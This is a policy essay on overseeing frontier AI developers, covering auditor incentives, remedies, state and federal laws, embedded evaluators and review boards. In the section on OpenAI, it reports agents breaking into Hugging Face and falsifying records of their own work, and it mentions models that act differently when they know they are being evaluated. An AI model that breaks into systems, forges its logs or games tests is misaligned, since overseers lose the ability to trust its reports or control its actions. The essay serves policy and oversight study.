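The energy company Enron chose Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, as its auditor. In 2000 it paid Andersen $52 million, about half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In early 2001, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had questioned some of its accounting, the firm took him off the Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing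 public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after most of Andersen's clients and staff had left.

This is hard to explain if we treat Andersen as a single decision-maker. The firm had revenue of about $9 billion a year and lost nearly everything over a client that brought in less than 1 percent of that revenue. But the partners in Houston depended on Enron far more than the firm did, and presumably did not expect to be caught. Even a huge L is a weak deterrent if the people writing the report think p is close to zero.

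Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law created a board that registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. A committee of the company's independent directors, rather than its managers, would now choose the auditor, though the company would still pay. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not agree.

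The inspections seem to have helped. Some foreign governments refused to admit the board's inspectors, although companies in those countries also sold shares in the United States. In a 2016 article, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. He found no such difference before the inspections began. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse them, but the result suggests that checking auditors' work can improve it even if their clients still pay them.

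Punishing a large auditor has become harder since Andersen's fall. According to Scholl, governments have avoided destroying other big accounting firms because so few are left. He notes that an accounting firm that worked for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined just $745,000.

### Fewer clients, rarer disasters

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms served the plants in the study. The FRONTIER Act would probably require only a handful of AI developers to hire an IVO. An IVO might have two to four clients, and an honest report about one could lead the others to leave. In the example, suppose the IVO also had a 10 percent chance of losing each of three other clients, worth $20 million each, if it reported honestly. The expected cost of honesty would then rise by $6 million, to $16 million.

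A small number of clients also makes supervision easier. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat only a fifth of the readings, but an AI regulator could check part of every report.

Deciding whether the report was false would be harder. An engineer can check a reading of a chimney's smoke by measuring the smoke again ten days later and comparing the two numbers. A compliance audit of an AI developer is fairly similar, because a second auditor can look at the same records to see whether the company ran a test when it said it did. This requires records the company made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that without such records, oversight begins too late.

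An adequacy assessment is harder to check, because competent IVOs can disagree. An IVO that gave a lenient opinion to keep a client could claim it was simply more optimistic. Regulators could compare narrower findings, such as whether a particular attack gets past a filter, but an IVO could get all of these right and still draw too favourable a conclusion.

The victims also differ. Investors who bought bad mortgage securities lost their own money, so they had a reason to doubt the next AAA rating. A factory's neighbours have no contract with the factory or its auditor, and people killed in an epidemic that a model helped start would be in the same position. The developer's customers may not protect them, and Scholl thinks some might even like a lenient IVO, seeing it as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

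Gujarat is therefore a better comparison than Wall Street for harm to outsiders. But Gujarat's regulator could shut plants down, and the plants at greatest risk of closure were the ones that reduced their pollution. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could reject an IVO's recommendation without a penalty unless the danger became imminent, so honest reports might lead to less change at an AI company than they did at Gujarat's plants.

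### Trying out the remedies

The table shows each remedy applied to the original example, on the assumption that the client's $20 million is five years of profit at $4 million a year.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $10 million | $5 million |
| Random assignment | q falls to 10% | $2 million | $5 million |
| Pooled fees, but the developer still chooses | None | $10 million | $5 million |
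| Rotation, with one year left | F falls to $4 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Government re-checks 20% of reports and catches half the false passes among them | p rises to 14.5% | $10 million | $14.5 million |
| Lawsuits | L rises to $150 million | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Revocation, for an IVO with three other clients | L rises to $160 million | $10 million | $8 million |

Random assignment works because the developer can no longer dismiss the auditor. A small risk remains because the auditor may hope for consulting work from the developer, and its staff may hope for jobs there. Scholl's worry about competition is partly answered by Gujarat, where auditors could not compete for a plant's favour but earned more if they were accurate. A regulator could likewise assign more developers to the IVOs whose findings were most often confirmed by re-checks. It would need a fair measure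 of accuracy and several IVOs to choose from, but Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the necessary skills.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to put money into a common fund that pays evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A pool can ensure that the fee covers the work, which the market price in Gujarat often did not. But evaluators would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if developers chose them, so pooled fees need to be combined with a system that assigns evaluators to developers.

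Rotation has the most effect near the end of an auditor's term. An auditor with four years left would still have $16 million at stake, and honesty would cost it $8 million, more than a false pass would. Shorter terms would help, but a new auditor needs time to understand a complicated company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such companies. The table leaves out another benefit of rotation, which is that an auditor who knows a rival will take over next year has to consider what the rival will find.

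Of the remedies in the table, only re-checks make a false pass expensive enough on their own to deter the auditor while letting the developer choose and dismiss it. Re-checking a fifth of reports would not quite deter the IVO that feared losing three other clients, for which honesty cost $16 million. The government would have to re-check about a quarter. The re-checkers would also have to be good at their work. If they caught only one in five of the false passes they examined, p would rise to just 8.8 percent, and the temptation would remain even in the original example.

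Other evaluators and employees can also raise the chance of exposure. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 suggesting that companies give several evaluation groups as much access as their own safety staff. A group that kept quiet about a fault would then risk another group reporting it. The signers also asked companies to use evaluators who control what they publish and disclose their conflicts of interest. Employees can expose a false pass if they can report it safely. Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process and lets covered employees use a state hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

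Lawsuits and revocation both increase L, so they do little if p is small. An auditor also cannot pay more than it owns. If an IVO has $50 million left after losing its clients, a court award of $50 billion deters it no more than one of $50 million. Lawsuits could also make IVOs overcautious, as they seem to have made rating agencies.

The threat of revocation deters an IVO most when it has many other clients, but officials would also find those IVOs hardest to do without. Combining revocation with the re-checks in the table makes it much more effective and raises the average cost of a false pass to about $23 million.

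### Letting an insurer choose

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance, which would put the insurers' capital behind their assessments of risk. An insurer that hired a lenient examiner would lose money if the developer caused an accident. The examiner's client would therefore gain from an honest report, which would lower q in the model.

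A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from that wider protection, so it may be willing to invest in it. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for better safety tests that no single developer would fund.

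Insurers are not ready to do this, however. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers cannot see which models their customers use, or whether customers have the controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. Freedman and Hadfield expect IVOs to supply the trusted assessments that insurers lack, so insurance might have to follow independent verification rather than replace it.

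Insurance would work best for accidents whose full cost a policy can cover. If a policy paid at most $1 billion, the insurer would lose the same amount in a disaster that cost $1 billion as in one that cost $1 trillion.

### The remedies that legislators chose

The enacted California laws, the Illinois law and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, covered in the table, mostly leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

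| Remedy | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No | No | No |
| Pooled fees | No | No | No |
| Fee may not depend on the result | Yes, for IVOs | Yes | Yes, for compliance auditors |
| Compulsory change of auditor | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Government re-checks | None reported | None reported | Under Secretary may order another assessment |
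| Lawsuits against auditors | Possible under ordinary state law | No private right to sue under the Act | IVOs almost fully protected |
| Loss of licence or registration | Yes | No licence to lose | Yes, for IVOs |

All three have rules against conflicts of interest. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The payment rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor may still worry about losing next year's contract, which is the source of the $20 million in the example.

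Careless auditors also have the least to fear in Illinois. A summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the attorney general can enforce. Even if the law allowed a $3 million penalty on the auditor, it would increase L in the example by only 3 percent. Publishing the reports may do more to deter carelessness, because a researcher who finds a fault in a model can check whether the auditor mentioned it, unless the developer has removed the relevant passage.

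California's November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, which would change auditors' incentives more than anything else in these proposals. But without re-checks, p would still be low, and an assigned auditor could do as little work as possible.

The FRONTIER Act combines a severe penalty, revocation, with a power to re-check IVO reports. But the Under Secretary does not have to use that power, and might not if money were short or the developer had friends in the administration. Congress could require her to re-check a random fifth of the reports each year, the same proportion that the engineers repeated in Gujarat.

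## Are there enough qualified auditors, and can they see enough?

Even an honest auditor needs to know what to look for and needs access from the developer. Illinois will need its first auditors in 2028. James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, complain that the state requires an audit by "a profession that does not exist". They run a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from a new profession, but nobody yet decides who may practice as a frontier AI auditor or disciplines auditors for bad work.

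### Who could do the work today?

The large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written set of controls, and Illinois mainly wants that kind of check. They can hire AI specialists, but the Malackowskis think it will be harder to fit the specialists' work into a method that also meets auditing standards.

Specialist evaluators have the technical skill to audit AI models. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests what frontier models can do and how they behave. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce builds tools for examining models. Most such groups are small non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and it is unclear who will pay for them to grow. They test models but have little experience certifying that a company followed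 its rules.

The Malackowskis add that many evaluators do research with the developers they would examine, and they say Illinois forbids this. They overstate the ban, which covers only financial interests, so two organisations can still write a paper together if no financial interest is involved.

Standards bodies write audit methods but do not carry out or sign audits, though their work may have to come first. At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said lawmakers should define what an AI audit measures, perhaps with help from the International Organization for Standardization (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

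Government institutes can handle classified information more easily than private groups, but as Brundage and colleagues point out, most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. The institutes are trying to help private evaluators get started. In July 2026 an international network of these institutes, NAAIMES (2026), issued guidance for new evaluators, which the UK's AISI (2026) describes as the network's first on best practice. The guidance covers automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and concentrates on tests already written by others. An organisation could use it to measure a model's knowledge of biology, but not to find out whether managers had ignored the result.

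### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 paper proposing frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. The company may be using a riskier model internally, or may give the audited model a new tool the following week. It may also protect its model weights poorly even if its public service is well secured.

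The paper's definition of an audit requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside testing at the end of 2025 did not meet that standard, because most evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers, as a customer can. The definition is also meant for models whose weights stay private. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would probably get more work if governments adopted the definition.

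The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What a developer could still hide | Rough cost | Feasible when? (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off; selected documents; key staff | A gap between its documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
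| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff from several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; a secret training run | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
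| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and surprise inspections by several teams | Only methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty", and their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments starting soon.

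The difference between the bottom two levels matters in Illinois, where the auditor must say whether a developer followed its framework. At AAL-1, an auditor might read a policy that requires a biological test before every release, along with the company's statement that it ran the test. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the tests and examine records of the release decision. An Illinois auditor working at AAL-1 could therefore miss a developer's failure to follow its framework.

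Developers can afford the audits. A company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would spend about 0.2 percent of that revenue on a $1 million audit. The top two assurance levels are hard to reach because the necessary tools are missing. For example, AAL-4 requires a reliable way to prove that a company's chips did no secret training, and the paper describes that level as infeasible at present.

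### Six days at OpenAI

A recent investigation shows how much work even a narrow examination can take. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt tried to work out why, and describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were METR staff, and the third came from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

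They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

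METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators value at roughly $400,000, or about $22,000 per person per day on site. The total is as much as Brundage and colleagues expected a whole AAL-1 audit to cost, so an IVO that had to buy its own computing power would need a much larger budget than the January estimates suggest.

The three investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest had run on an unreleased one. GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. It left a large amount of data out of one chart and invented differences between two sets of records. Its analysis also tended to adopt the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators noticed no lies, but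 said they could not rule them out.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on a scope of seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the quality of the company's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say publicly whether it had removed anything important. They stated that it had not, except in cases marked in the text.

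METR had just published a list of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, to see whether it misbehaves again in similar situations. They should also be able to interview staff, read complete records and search the training data for earlier incidents. At OpenAI, investigators got the interviews and most of the records. They could not run the main model, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too.

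More access made the report better. At first the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning tasks to hundreds of others.

The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and their report does not flatter OpenAI. They had no fee to lose, but their independence was still under pressure because they had to think about future invitations. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure, but paying auditors from a common fund would not.

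### What a test can and cannot show

Even with full access, government agencies and private firms alike would still have to rely on immature tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether a result means much outside the situation tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

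ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI's agents were working on in July, shows how a flawed test can mislead. In each task, the agent must break into a program using one particular weakness. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way, Wijk and colleagues report. If the true figure is 35 percent, an agent that obeys the rules can score at most 65 percent. A score of 60 percent would look mediocre, even though the agent had solved more than nine in ten of the tasks that can be solved within the rules.

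The impossible tasks also gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, and some of the agents tried to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7 percent of the records, an agent made a command appear to return something it had not. These attempts were small and easy to spot, but an auditor who relies on such records would have trouble spotting a better forgery.

A test that works as intended can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, the dangerous behaviour will happen about 100 times a day.

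That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal bad behaviour in ordinary use. Evaluators would have to make their tests more realistic, or monitor the model during training and while the company's staff are using it.

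Tests can also become too easy for new models. If one model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 99, the test cannot show whether the successor is slightly or vastly better. Writing harder questions takes experts and time, and developers release new models every few months. The guidance from NAAIMES covers existing tests, so it helps least with a model that can do something new.

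Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, both governments and private evaluators might soon be unable to verify developers' claims that their models will stay under control. Apollo wants that access for itself, but the limits of testing support its argument. If testing a finished model cannot settle whether it is safe, the examiner needs to know how the company trained it and what it has done in-house.

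### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such an arrangement credible. This is the letter that asked companies to give several groups as much access as their own safety staff, although it makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, along with Andrew Freedman of Fathom and Miles Brundage. Its other main conditions are that:

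- no developer owns or governs the evaluator or does other significant business with it;
- evaluators can describe their methods, findings and access publicly, and talk directly to the company's board;
- the company may remove only certain sensitive material from a report, and only for a limited time;
- evaluators are safe from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding if the findings are unwelcome.

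The letter also points to AEF-1, a standard set of terms that some evaluators have begun to use. The letter does not say who should pay, a question the signers would probably have found harder to agree on.

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that it would work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Each company's share would average at least $200 million a year, enough for about 200 audits at the lowest AAL-2 price. Accenture could help with the shortage of auditors because it can recruit on a larger scale than a small non-profit can. But it also makes money by helping businesses use AI, and it would be ruled out under the letter's terms if it did significant other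 business with Anthropic.

The developers were less open about publication than about access. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A few days later, Anthropic agreed to terms with METR that were much closer to the letter. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR may challenge a redaction in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its results.

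OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people assess the company's risks | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Needs approval to publish |
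| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold some information |
| METR | OpenAI | Assesses how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing the company's own tests of model behaviour | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
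| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | OpenAI | Examines models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports several of these limits. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI concedes in its own announcement that METR's job is smaller than METR wanted. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report carried in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied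 that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Employees might still hesitate to tell auditors about problems. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, an engineer who knows about a skipped test now has reason to wonder whether it is safe to mention it.

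Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of groups but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That is hard to dispute, since employees do not normally need permission to talk to one another. But OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what it could not see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. Readers who know that the evaluators never saw part of the training can at least discount their conclusions about it.

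A narrow task can also produce a clearer answer than open-ended access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes taking a specific safety claim and trying to prove or disprove it. A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch a model trying to switch the monitoring off. An evaluator can test that claim and report a result, while six people with access to the office but no specific question might find nothing useful in four months. However, the developer might choose only claims it expects to pass, as OpenAI could by deciding the scope.

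All these arrangements are voluntary. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can decline to renew the arrangement, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given any evaluator the power to stop a release.

### Would a licence create the profession or restrict it?

The United States would need 30 to 60 evaluators if each of its five to ten frontier AI companies had one resident team of six, the size of the teams that METR sent to Anthropic and Apollo sent to OpenAI. Two teams per company, in line with the letter's request for several groups, would take 60 to 120 evaluators, and a government that re-checked their reports would need more. These numbers are not enormous, but METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that there are few experienced groups.

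A licence could make this shortage worse. A developer's recent employees probably know best where its problems are, but Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period before they become auditors. A strict licensing office might also reasonably ask whether METR is independent of a company that gave it $400,000 worth of free computing. If the office decided it was not, the government would lose one of its most experienced candidates.

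Loose rules create a different problem, which is that more weak auditors get licensed. Suppose 20 organisations apply for a licence and only five are good. A strict office might license four of the good ones and one weak one. A lenient office might license all five good ones and ten weak ones. If the government assigned licensed auditors at random, a developer would have a 20 percent chance of getting a weak one under the strict office and a 67 percent chance under the lenient one.

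Strict licensing achieves less when developers choose their own auditors. A developer who wants an easy audit needs only one weak firm with room for another client, and even a strict licensing office has licensed one. Strict entry rules therefore work better when the government also assigns the auditors.

There is some historical precedent for starting before a profession exists. The Malackowskis point to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. They also cite the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building a profession around auditing public companies. In both cases, though, the examiners had something definite to check, such as whether a wire overheated or whether the accounts matched the books. An adequacy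 assessor of an AI developer has nothing that definite to check, although a compliance auditor does.

This is a reason to license compliance audits and adequacy assessments differently. Accounting firms could start compliance audits fairly soon, hiring specialists for the technical parts. Licences for adequacy assessments could begin by covering a single danger, so that a biosecurity group could judge a developer's biological safeguards without needing to understand hacking. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar system, with several grades of accreditation, endorsements for particular specialities, and lead auditors who hire subcontractors.

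Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the American board that inspects the auditors of public companies. For AI, these inspections may matter more than entry requirements, because nobody yet knows which qualifications make a good auditor. A licensing office that demanded ten years' experience would exclude nearly everyone who has tested a frontier model. The office could instead admit applicants on modest evidence of skill, insist on independence from the start, and repeat part of their early work before renewing their licences.

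## Could institutional review boards do the job instead?

An institutional review board (IRB) decides whether a project may start, whereas an auditor examines a company that has already decided what to build. American universities and hospitals have used IRBs for decades, so a government that wanted one for AI could adapt an existing design. But it would have to change whom the board protects, because IRBs protect the people who take part in a study, and most people whom a dangerous model might hurt would not be participants.

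### How an American IRB works

Between 1932 and 1972, the US government studied syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what disease they had. The scandal led to the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out ethical principles, and eventually to the Common Rule of 1991, a regulation that many federal agencies share.

If one of these agencies funds an institution's research on people, the institution needs an IRB's approval. The FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A company that spends its own money and is not testing a medical product generally doesn't need an IRB.

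Jordan (2019) explains in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that an institutional review board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not vote on projects in which they have a conflict of interest. Researchers send the board a plan that covers the study's purpose, how they will choose participants and how they will obtain consent. Harmless studies may be exempt, one or two members can approve many low-risk ones, and the rest go to the full board.

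An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. A university's managers can stop a study the IRB has approved, but cannot approve one it has refused. The board can also suspend a study if the researchers break the rules or a participant suffers unexpected serious harm.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the federal health department, oversees the boards together with the FDA. Institutions register their boards and sign a written promise, called an assurance, to follow the rules. OHRP's main power is over federal research funding. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, it suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The threat of such a suspension would mean little to an AI developer funded by customers and investors.

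### Why most AI development falls outside the rules

Training a model does not usually count as research on human subjects, even if a federal agency pays for it. The Common Rule applies when researchers deal with living people or use private information that identifies them, and using most training text involves neither.

The rule also excludes the danger that matters most here from a board's review. Under the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, an IRB weighing a study's risks should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The rule's example is effects on public policy, so its drafters may not have been thinking about weapons, but the wording covers them too.

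Suppose a university uses a federal grant to test whether a chatbot helps beginners grow a virus. The IRB would ask whether the volunteers understood the risks and whether the chemicals could hurt them. It would not consider the chance that a stranger might later use the published results to start an epidemic.

Some ethics committees will see more AI projects anyway. In September 2026 the World Health Organization published recommendations for reviewing health research that involves AI (WHO, 2026). But because these cover only health research, they would not bring the training of a general-purpose model before a committee.

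### Jordan's AI research committee

Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, thought biosafety committees were a better model for AI than IRBs. Unlike IRBs, these committees consider harm to people outside the study. They must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution. In 1974, scientists learning to combine DNA from different organisms called for a pause in some of their own experiments because they could not tell what they might create. Local biosafety committees began reviewing the work when it resumed.

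Biosafety committees sort organisms into four risk groups and examine the most dangerous ones most closely. A few experiments, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it, also require approval from the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Jordan proposed a similar system for AI. Each institution would have a committee with at least seven members, including AI experts and one outsider. As AI systems became more capable, another member would represent their interests, as vets do for laboratory animals. The riskiest projects would also go to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise.

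| Risk group | Possible harm | Jordan's example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None to people's welfare or ability to make decisions | Software that predicts how well someone will play a game | Researchers notify the local committee |
| 2 | Limited, if people take precautions in time | Diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it | Local committee approves the project first |
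| 3 | Significant; researchers should develop countermeasures alongside the system | AI to which people become emotionally attached | Local and federal committees |
| 4 | Irreparable, with no countermeasure in sight | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control | Local and federal committees |

These groups rank AI mainly by how much it might weaken people's judgement or sense of self. Jordan dealt with weapons and surveillance separately, and wanted the federal committee to review them if possible. She also wanted a public register of projects, like the one for clinical trials. Drug companies already use such registers without giving away all their secrets, so she thought AI developers could too.

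The comparison with biology is imperfect because an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. A biologist usually knows which organism an experiment will use, so a committee can look up its risk group beforehand. A committee reviewing AI development would have to rely on predictions, like the certification board in *Certified Safe*, and reconsider them as training went on.

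Committees that meet rarely would also struggle to keep up. The VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026) record that its biosafety committee decided in February 2026 to make most approvals last three years, but to require annual approval for projects it screens for dual use, meaning potential use for harm. Annual review may be enough for a laboratory that works with the same microbe all year, but an AI developer could release several models in that time. An AI committee would have to review projects again whenever a model changed substantially. The biosafety minutes are public, though, and show who attended and how they voted, a practice worth copying.

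### Two ideas from Stanford

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a board to help decide who should get access to powerful models. A developer would announce which models were available for research. Outside researchers would explain what they wanted to study, what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The board would then make a recommendation, and the developer would decide.

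This board was meant to open up models that companies kept private, at least as much as to prevent dangerous releases. It would be useful for a model that should go to some people before others, such as one that can find weaknesses in software. It would be much less useful against a reckless company, which could ignore its advice.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review considers harm to society, which IRBs leave out. Researchers who want money from a participating grant programme must describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of professors from several disciplines discusses the plan with them, and they get no money until they finish the process.

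In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) studied an ethics review panel's first year with a large AI grant programme. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. Because so few people answered, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, dual use, and whom the data represented.

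These results show that researchers will put up with such a review and that many believe it changes their work. They do not show that it prevented any harm, and people who depend on a grant may be reluctant to criticise the process that releases it. Still, the method could work inside an AI company. Researchers there need computing power more than grants, so the company could withhold it from a large training run until a panel had reviewed the team's plan.

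### Boards inside AI companies

A company can also set up a board without waiting for a law. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that such a board could review individual releases as an IRB reviews studies, but with a wider concern for safety. The board could also check the company's risk assessments, hire outside testers and protect employees who report problems.

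A review board can be made up of employees or set up as a separate organisation. Employees know how the company works and whom to ask, but managers can close an internal board whenever they like. An outside board can sign a contract with the company that makes its decisions binding, but it cannot physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence for the company is paying damages for breaking the contract.

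When they wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only such board they knew of that could make binding decisions. It can overrule the company on whether to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram. A trust funded by Meta pays for the board, whose members reportedly earn six-figure salaries. But restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas holding back a new AI model could cost a company a lot.

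Other boards did not last. Google closed an advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over two of its members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of 11 people. In 2022 the company announced plans for drones that would carry Tasers in schools, without consulting the board first, and nine members resigned. Public resignations can embarrass a company, but members can't use that pressure again once they have left.

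In September 2024, OpenAI gave more power to a board of this kind, a safety committee of its directors led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. The committee would oversee major releases and could delay one until the company addressed the committee's concerns. That is close to an IRB's power over a study, although it came from the company rather than from law.

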